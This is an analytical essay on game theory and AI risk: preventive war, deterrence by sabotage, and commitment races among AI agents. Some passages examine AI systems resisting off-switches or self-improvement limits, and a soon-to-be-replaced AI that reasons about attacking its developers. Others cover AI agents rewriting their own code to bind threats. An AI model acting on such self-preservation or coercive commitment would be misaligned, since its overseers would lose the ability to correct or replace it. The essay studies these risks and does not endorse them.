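If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so B will leave A at most 0.2. The best peace A can believe in is therefore worth 1.2, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting, so A attacks.

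| A's chance of winning next year | War now | Best credible peace | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Peace |

Both sides would prefer splitting the prize to fighting a war. If A got 0.7 of the prize each year and B got 0.3, A would end up with 1.4 over two years and B with 0.6, whereas war gives them 1.3 and 0.5. But next year B will have no reason to hand over 0.7.

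Nobody in this example is unsure of anything, so better information about B's intentions would not prevent the war. B will take what its strength allows, as most states have done, but it doesn't hate A or plan to destroy it. This assumption is much weaker than changkun's, that those who are able become willing, and so it is easier to believe. A would be safe if B could prove that it will not use its future strength, but B would have to prove this about a later, stronger version of itself, which may have different leaders.

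The result is sensitive to what is at stake. Let w₁ be A's chance of winning now, w₂ its chance after the shift, c the cost of war to each side, and N the number of years that follow the shift. War is then better for A than any credible peace when

w₁ + N(w₁ − w₂) > 1 + 2c

In the example, the left side is 1.3 and the right side is 1.2. If war cost each side more than 0.15, there would be a peace A could accept. But if the prize lasted for ten years after the shift, A would fight even if the war cost it 2.8, or nearly three years of the whole prize. People who say that the winner of an AI race will dominate the world forever are in effect saying that N is enormous.

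### Why a gradual decline is safer

Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon showed that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a shift in power if it is continuous. To see why, let A's chance of winning fall from 0.7 to 0.1 over the same two years, but in half-yearly steps. The prize is now worth 0.5 each half-year, and the two sides can agree on a new division every time:

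| Half-year | A's chance of winning | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A receives 1.35 in total, slightly more than the 1.3 it could expect from war, and B never does better by fighting than by accepting its share. A loses as much power as before, but at the intermediate steps it is still strong enough to insist on a decent share. The danger comes from large shifts in power before the parties can bargain again.

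Goldstein lists sudden shifts in power that scholars have linked to a higher risk of war, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Powell argued that the same mechanism drives preemptive war. When attacking first brings a large advantage, power shifts to whichever side attacks, so each side loses strength by waiting even if neither is growing stronger.

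### People and the systems they build

Goldstein applies the theory to war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with us. He expects people to be the declining side, because developers can make AI systems more capable with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as systems grow, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. People would then have a reason to attack while they could still win, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar loop as a game with a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, in which an AI gains more from confrontation if it expects people to attack.

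Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are bargains over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows some of the shift that people fear, and an AI that accepts an off-switch weakens itself in every later negotiation.

Goldstein also doubts that such a war would stay limited. Human enemies often stop at lines that both recognise, such as a coast, a border, or the use of nuclear weapons, and each spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. His remedies include giving AI systems their own territory, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. To address the power shift itself, he mainly proposes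 capping the growth of AI capabilities.

A cap is possible because people cause this power shift themselves, unlike states watching a rival's economy grow. A developer can stop losing power relative to its AI systems by no longer training stronger ones. But it may be afraid to stop if other developers continue, so the shift in power from people to AI is largely a by-product of competition among people.

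The theory also fits poorly if "AI" is treated as a single rising party. AI becomes more powerful mostly through successor systems, whose goals an existing system may not share. Such a system is in decline, because its developers will replace it, and its best chance to act is now. Suppose it has a 10% chance of defeating its developers today and none after its retirement. With the same prize and losses from fighting as in the earlier example, fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it. Its developers could therefore avert the conflict with a small concession, anything the system values at more than 0.1. But they would have to know what it values and deliver it before the system's retirement, since it has little reason to trust a promise that they could break afterwards.

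### Deterrence by sabotage

The most discussed plan for dealing with a sudden shift between states is to threaten to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals. If it keeps control of the system, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may destroy everybody. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and since the state can foresee this, it will not try.

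In their account, the shift is so sudden because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research entirely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A country that was one year ahead of its rival when this began would be five and a half years ahead six months later, if the rival continued at the old speed.

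Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. A rival might begin with espionage, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, then threats to assets unrelated to AI. Protecting a project from these attacks would be difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be open to sabotage by insiders. They conclude that mutual vulnerability is already the default, and that states should maintain it by building data centres far from cities, making clear what would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections.

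In the two-year example, suppose that A can sabotage B's rise at a loss of 0.05 to itself. If the sabotage succeeds, A keeps its 0.7 chance of winning and gets 0.7 of the prize each year, for a total of 1.35 after subtracting the loss. That is better for A than either war or the best credible peace, and if B expects it, B gains nothing by starting the project. If the sabotage fails, A gets 0.7 this year and at most 0.2 next year, for a total of at most 0.85 after the same loss. Sabotage therefore has to be more than 90% likely to work to be better for A than open war.

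Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found in "Known Unknowns" (2014) that this kind of deterrence depends on whether rivals can see a state investing in new military power. If they can, the threat of preventive war stops the state from investing. If they can't, the state may hope to gain the power before they can stop it, and rivals who know this may attack without proof that it is investing. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop a weapons programme that did not exist.

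Sabotage as a deterrent has many critics. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assesses the proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out RAND's main objections: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, intelligence about the other's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make measures short of missile strikes useless. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

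Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction down into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone | 70% |
| China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
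| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and modest changes to them alter the result considerably. Three probabilities of 80% would give 51%, and three of 50% would give 12.5%. But the breakdown shows that the plan can fail for quite different reasons. China might not believe in superintelligence, might believe that it can copy American models soon enough, or might fear retaliation. If it struck with its long-range missiles, the United States apparently could not tell that the strike was not nuclear.

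Delaney also argues that if AI improves too quickly, China may notice too late to attack, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain an advantage worth attacking over. The argument for preventive attack holds only if the pace is somewhere in between, which Delaney puts at months to years. Even then, the United States could enlarge its projects gradually, so that no single step provoked an attack. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, Russia is not sure which incursions would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, and the uncertainty probably restrains it.

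Delaney notes that anyone who favours the plan has a reason to leave data centres open to foreign spying and cyberattack, so that rivals never need missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models from theft by terrorists, and it would be hard to design a data centre that keeps terrorists out while letting a foreign intelligence service in.

### What nuclear weapons leave unchanged

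A preventive war over AI makes most sense if the leader could soon disarm its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would make this possible. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the damage from retaliation raises the gain needed to justify a first strike, but in its model of the AGI race the loser cannot retaliate, so each side has a strong reason to move first.

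Fearon disputes that premise in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate its odds of success. The defender could multiply decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

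Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. In a world without nuclear weapons it could not resist a determined great power alone, but its arsenal makes an invasion too dangerous. A country that fell far behind in AI might be equally secure. In the earlier formula, its w₂ would stay high when its survival was at stake, and the cost of a preventive war would far exceed the gain from a larger share of the world economy. Fearon doubts that AGI justifies intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, and worries more about terrorists using it to make weapons.

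This argument depends on leaders believing it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that a government may attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. The rival could encourage this mistake by boasting about its future dominance. Smaller attacks can also happen when national survival is not at stake. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, although it was already fighting and was not trying to prevent a sudden gain in AI capability.

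Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider a preventive attack more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one. The two-year example suggests one possible reason. If a leader's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, war is worth 1.7 to it and the best credible peace is worth 1.6. If a weaker state's chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, war is worth only 0.9 and peace is worth 1.2. Both lose the same amount of power, but the leader is more likely to win a war today. This difference matters less when the prize lasts for many years.

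### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify such a race also count against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If both are true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

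They also argue that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene in time. But developers are most likely to lose control of the system during such a leap. A government that did keep control would have so much power over its own citizens that democracy might not survive. If rivals can steal the technology by spying, the leader's advantage disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

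Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to do so. That would leave plenty of room for imperfect inspection. But the conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which reflects Katzke and Futerman's view that even a state racing alone would probably suffer from war, loss of control or tyranny. A government that put that payoff at 12 would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

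In one of their examples, such a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% risk that its rival will build the system instead, which it considers just as bad. It therefore races, even though both countries would be safer if neither did. It would hold back if inspections lowered the second risk below 10%, or if evidence showed that the first was above 20%. People who think a race is dangerous even for the winner find this argument persuasive, but advocates of racing tend to dispute that danger.

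### How fast and how visibly AI is improving

The evidence from late 2026 does not settle whether AI development is about to speed up suddenly. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026).

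The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much sharper change. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

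DeepMind's steady index is compatible with this forecast. Suppose AI could instantly make every code change that needs no human help, while the rest took as long as before. If people were needed for 88% of the work, it would go only about 14% faster overall. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 10%, ten times as fast. Progress could therefore look steady for a long time and then accelerate as the last human steps disappeared. DeepMind's report is better evidence about the past year than about the next one, and the forecast depends heavily on one laboratory's experience carrying over to the future.

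Rivals may also find it hard to judge a system's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders' estimates of the computing power it used were typically too high. Rivals can spot a new data centre by satellite, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a rival can learn something by counting chips, though less than it might think. The importance of algorithms also weakens Goldstein's proposed cap on computing power, which would slow development, because developers could keep improving their systems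 within the limit.

### Months of warning or centuries of delay

Whether a gain in capability counts as sudden depends on how often the parties can check on each other. If civilizations A and B are 200 light years apart, A's latest picture of B is 200 years old, and a strike at the speed of light takes another 200 years to arrive, so A has to consider what B might have become 400 years after the picture. On Earth, a government can look at a construction site again next week, and a missile arrives within the hour.

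changkun's formulas show how much this matters. Suppose that B would have to end up ten times as capable as A expects in order to be lethal. Let random surprises move B's capability by about 20% in a typical year, independently of earlier surprises. The chance γ of a lethal leap then depends on how long A has to wait:

| Time before A can check and act | γ if surprises follow a bell curve | Highest possible γ, whatever their pattern |
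|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Practically 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 0.01% | 8% |
| 100 years | 12% | 75% |
| 400 years | 28% | No useful limit |

A technological leap that would be negligibly likely within a year can become likely over a delay of centuries, even if the nature of technology is the same. Such a delay also takes away A's option to wait. A government that postpones an attack for a month accepts a month of risk and may learn something in the meantime, whereas Liu's hunter must accept several centuries of risk.

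AI could be less predictable than this. If a typical year's surprise were five times as large, the bell-curve figure for one year would be about 1% and the highest possible figure 19%. If each advance made the next one come sooner, surprises would compound and the table would understate the danger. Mistakes in A's estimate of B have the same effect as real surprises. Kaplan finds that outsiders misjudge the computing power behind new models, which is a reason for states to allow for a higher γ. Even so, a few months of partial warning give states time to ask questions, make threats and negotiate, which Liu's civilizations never have.

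AI agents can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, but that alone doesn't protect them against a rival's sudden gain in capability. The rival's owner may give it a thousand times more computing power or replace it with a newer model between two messages. Agents may have a better remedy for the commitment problem than states do. In the two-year example, B could run a program that hands over 0.7 of the prize next year whatever B wants by then, which would leave both sides better off than war would. The promise would be credible only if B's owner could not replace that program along with the rest of the agent.

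## Racing to be the first to commit

A rising power that could bind itself to share its future gains would remove its rival's reason for preventive war. But an agent that can make binding promises can usually make binding threats too, and agents in a commitment race end up with bad outcomes because they can bind themselves too easily.

### Kokotajlo's argument

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from consequentialists in the narrow sense, agents that ignore how their options arose. Suppose that A and B can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. If A binds itself to refuse any deal that gives it less than $9, B doesn't care how A became bound and takes the $1.

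Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can take nearly everything. Reputation normally limits this, since even a narrow consequentialist won't give in to a threat if doing so invites more threats. This protection fails when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough.

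"First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about A's commitment, the two clash just as if they had committed at the same time. B can also lose to a commitment that A hasn't made yet, if B predicts that A will make it. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore put an agent in the weaker position.

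The earlier chicken payoffs show how this leads to a crash. An agent that stands firm gets 1 if the other yields and −2 if the other also stands firm, while an agent that yields gets 0 or −1 in the same two cases. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has already committed. Committing then yields −0.2 on average and yielding −0.4, so both commit and both get −2. An agent that waits to see what the other has done never crashes, but an opponent that knows it will wait can commit without risk, leaving the waiting agent with −1 every time.

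Both agents would do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything. But each gains by committing a little earlier, when it knows less. An agent may therefore make its most important commitments while it is still quite foolish, even if it would later have become very wise.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) describes a formal model by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen that gives a similar result. Two parties can each try to commit at a small cost, the attempt sometimes fails, and an uncommitted party always gives in. In the only equilibrium, both try to commit to taking everything. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, the two parties end up with incompatible commitments 81% of the time. Trying to commit makes sense if a clash is no worse than getting nothing, because a party that expects the other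 to demand everything has little to lose by making the same demand, and it wins if the other's attempt fails.

Commitment races cause less trouble among people, partly because people are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. An AI agent might be able to commit just by changing its own code, and other agents that could read the code would believe the commitment. Some AI agents may also be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo presents all of these as strong claims, weakly held.

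The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization in London, gives an example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and by the time each has verified what the other did, both demands are fixed. Each AI could include a clause withdrawing its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible, but an opponent that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

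### Two fair rules that lead to war

A commitment race can end badly even if the agents are not greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory, realize that others may try to bully them, and alter themselves so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who does. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

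Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a small example shows how two reasonable rules can produce this result. Let x be what agent X receives and y what agent Y receives. The agents can reach any payoffs with x + y ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1, perhaps because Y has no use for more than 1. Both get 0 if they walk away and less than 0 if they fight.

John Nash's 1950 rule picks the outcome for which x times y is largest, which here is (1, 1). Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. X could get at most 2 and Y at most 1, so the rule picks (4/3, 2/3), two thirds of the maximum for each.

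| | X gets or demands | Y gets or demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Each insists on the rule that favors it | 4/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| Each accepts the rule that favors the other | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |

If each agent punishes anything less than its share under the rule that favors it, their demands add up to 7/3, but only 2 is available, so they fight.

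If Y could also receive up to 2, both rules would pick (1, 1), so they differ only in whether the cap on Y matters. Under Nash's rule it doesn't, because the cap removes only outcomes that the rule would not have picked anyway. The other rule gives Y less because the cap lowers the most Y could receive. Intelligent people have disagreed for fifty years about whether the cap should matter, and more intelligence would not obviously settle the question.

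The agents would have avoided the war if each had tolerated a shortfall of just 1/6. X would have settled for 7/6 and Y for 5/6, which add up to exactly 2. But an agent known to tolerate a shortfall of 1/6 can expect others to ask for that concession.

### When being readable is a weakness

Fear has opposite effects in the stag hunt and in chicken. Economists say that actions are strategic complements if each side is more inclined to be aggressive the more it expects aggression from the other, and strategic substitutes if each is less inclined. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, give a simple test, which also works in the notation of the earlier tables. If the opponent strikes with probability p, the advantage of striking, at a cost of c, over holding back is

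μ − c + p(d − μ)

When d, the loss from being struck while holding back, is larger than μ, the gain from striking alone, a higher p makes striking more attractive, and the actions are complements. When μ is larger, a higher p makes striking less attractive, and they are substitutes. With the earlier payoffs, the advantage of striking (or, in chicken, of standing firm) is:

| Chance that the other side is aggressive | Stag hunt (μ = 1, d = 4) | Chicken (μ = 3, d = 1) |
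|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +1 |
| 25% | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | +2 | −1 |

In a game of chicken, one side becomes more cautious and the other bolder as suspicion spreads. If everyone knows that one side is considerably more hostile, this process widens the difference until that side is very aggressive and the other submits. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's contrast between the First World War, often described as a spiral that nobody wanted, and the Second, often described as a failure to deter Hitler.

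Openness about how it decides is therefore good for an agent in a stag hunt but can be bad for it in chicken. In a stag hunt, an opponent that can see the agent will hold back has no reason to attack it, but in chicken, an opponent that can see the agent gives way to commitments will make one immediately. An agent that gives way would do better to hide how it decides, refuse to look at others' commitments, or commit before they do. Each of these makes a clash more likely if the other side does the same.

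DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, draws a related distinction between collective action problems and bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on the outcome they want and only need a safe way to reach it. Programs that read each other's code can solve many such problems, including the prisoner's dilemma, and more capable agents should be better at writing them. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different outcomes, each of which is better for both than a fight. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that greater capability will resolve these disagreements, because the obstacle is another agent, which may be becoming more capable too.

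*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that can read each other's code can still fail at bargaining. Ann and Bob each send an AI assistant to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and Ann and Bob both get 0.

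Ann and Bob could each send a flexible program, which proposes its owner's favorite slot but accepts the other slot if the other program is rigid, meaning that it only ever accepts its own owner's favorite. The best reply to a flexible program is a rigid one. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to send a flexible program because it seems sensible, they both send rigid ones and never meet, even though each program could read all of the other's code.

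### Who can bind themselves

Whether a dispute between states resembles a stag hunt or chicken depends partly on how much damage a war would do. Baliga and Sjöström (2017) model two countries that each hold part of a disputed territory. Either can challenge the other with an irreversible move, such as landing troops. If only one does so, the other must concede or fight, and if both do, they go to war. In this model, if war would do fairly little damage and the first mover has a large advantage, each country is more inclined to challenge when it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt (the actions are complements). Otherwise, it is less inclined to, as in chicken (the actions are substitutes). Disputes between nuclear powers should therefore look more like chicken, which may be why Khrushchev treated the Cold War as a series of such contests.

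Making war more destructive doesn't always discourage countries from challenging each other. Suppose that the country that moves first wins 60% of the time, that the winner takes the whole territory, and that neither country minds risk. A country that refuses to concede to the first mover then has a 40% chance of ending up with everything, but suffers the damage of war. If that damage is as bad for it as losing 10% of the territory, it will settle for a 30% share, so its opponent can safely demand 70%. If the damage is three times as bad, it will settle for 10%, and its opponent can demand 90%. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, increasing the damage from a low level therefore makes war more likely at first, because countries can gain more from a challenge. It makes war less likely only once the damage is very high.

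A government that declared it would bomb any foreign data centre above a certain size would be making this kind of challenge. However, governments usually bind themselves slowly and in public, by moving troops, signing treaties or staking their reputations. That gives a rival time to notice before it makes an incompatible commitment, and most governments can still back down, though they lose something by doing so.

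An AI system might be able to commit more credibly than its developers can. If it altered itself so that it could no longer give way, its developers might be able to confirm this by examining and testing it, while they could not offer it similar proof that they would never give way. Being easier to inspect would then help the system rather than its developers. But the developers can retrain the system as long as they control it, so its commitment would last only until they decided to remove it.

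Kokotajlo's argument applies best to AI agents facing each other, because they may be able to rewrite themselves instantly and may meet agents they have no history with. Copies of one model probably share a rule for what is fair, so they are less likely to clash over it, although their owners can still tell them to bargain hard.

### Refusing to be pushed around

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet somebody who seems committed. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 is no better than asking for $5, however early the player commits to it.

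Under this policy, Yudkowsky would accept a demand for $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time. He would get about 55 cents on average, when he could have had $1 for certain by always accepting. But nobody who expected him to respond this way would have a reason to demand $9.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. An agent with such a policy isn't a consequentialist in the narrow sense, and he thinks that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he worries about the agents that people actually build. Under the standard theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best response to what others do, which is what a bully hopes for. An AI system could pick up that idea from its designers or surroundings, find that it works well in most situations, and get caught in a race before learning anything better. Kokotajlo adds that bullying becomes less attractive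 as more agents have defenses against it. Yudkowsky said that he was describing a property that a solution should have and did not know how to derive one from first principles.

DiGiovanni is more doubtful that refusing unfair demands solves the problem, even for very capable agents. Refusing works if nearly everybody adopts the same policy, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to the policy. But agents in a commitment race choose before they have communicated, and the other side may have decided not to respond to anything, for the same reason Yudkowsky has. It may expect plenty of agents to comply with an unconditional demand.

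The policy also needs a shared idea of what is fair. In the earlier example, X regards 2/3 as Y's fair share, so it would accept Y's demand for 1 slightly less than 67% of the time. Y regards 1 as X's fair share, so it would accept X's demand for 4/3 slightly less than 75% of the time. That is much better than certain war, but they would still fail to reach a deal about a third or a quarter of the time, depending on who makes the demand.

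Yudkowsky has suggested a further step for agents that disagree about fairness. If the other side rejects an agent's fair offer, the agent makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, if the rejected outcome was worth 100 to each side, the agent might next offer one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other. Unless one side's idea of fairness is badly skewed, the two sides' offers meet, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it is owed.

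DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to take part in the procedure. A ruthless AI that is confident its opponent will back down may prefer to keep the threat of a terrible clash. If it agreed to the procedure, the opponent would know that any clash would be mild and would have less reason to limit its demands. The opponent could promise not to demand more than it otherwise would have, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

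DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how confident one can be that they will.

### Acting on an earlier self's behalf

Another proposed way out is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even if a different action looks better now. In the standard illustration, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

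Such an agent seems to have no need to hurry. It can keep learning about game theory until it meets a bully, then ask what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand and do that, even though it never made the commitment.

Martín Soto, who has worked on formal theories of updatelessness, argued in 2024 that this doesn't remove the problem. An agent gains by learning facts, because it can then respond to them, but it also gains by keeping its actions independent of certain facts, because others can exploit actions that depend on them. No known method secures both advantages in full. If the agent looks at everything before deciding which information to use, that decision depends on what it has seen. The agent may also learn things it would rather not know just by thinking about what its opponent is likely to do, which gives it a reason to stop thinking early.

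Two updateless agents in a game of chicken both ignore each other's commitments, so they are again choosing simultaneously. With the payoffs used here, each stands firm if it initially believes the other is less than 50% likely to do so. Nothing guarantees that their initial beliefs are compatible, so both may stand firm. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

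DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness prevents one kind of mistake. If two agents committed to different fairness rules only because neither had thought of the other's rule, a suitably open-minded updateless agent could correct the mistake after discovering it. This might save Kokotajlo's two systems, provided neither had deliberately chosen the rule that favored it.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that agents are under no real time pressure to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can delay looking for as long as it likes while it thinks. It can also choose a moderate demand, and limit the damage if the two demands are slightly incompatible.

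In the post's example, two agents divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment shrinks the other agent's share and so triggers more punishment, but the reductions get smaller, and both agents end up with 47%. The second punishment discourages gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and be no worse off if the other refused.

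This method works much less well when the demands overlap a lot. Under the same rule, two agents that demand 55% each end up with 35% each, two that demand 60% end up with 20%, and two that demand two thirds end up with nothing. The method therefore depends on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands quite accurately.

The post's author found a more serious flaw within four days. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This would prevent some disastrous clashes, and it seems harmless because the exception can't have encouraged the opponent to bind itself. But if agents add such exceptions, those that bind themselves early and in ignorance still win, which restarts the race. The author kept only the more modest claim that the method can stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

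### Making a clash less harmful

Agents that can't be relied on to agree about who should get what may still agree to settle their dispute less destructively. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory. The first has a 70% chance of winning, and each would suffer damage worth a tenth of the territory's value. If they held a lottery with the same odds instead, the first country's expected gain would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 of the territory's value and the second's from 0.2 to 0.3, without either having to lower its demands.

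Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work out an example for chicken:

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players get the new payoffs by writing "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and binding themselves to act on the result. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crash with probability 5/12, and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. The other improvements come from an action that is worth nothing to the player who takes it and 8 to the other player. Neither player would normally choose it, but they can agree to use it and share the gains through a payment.

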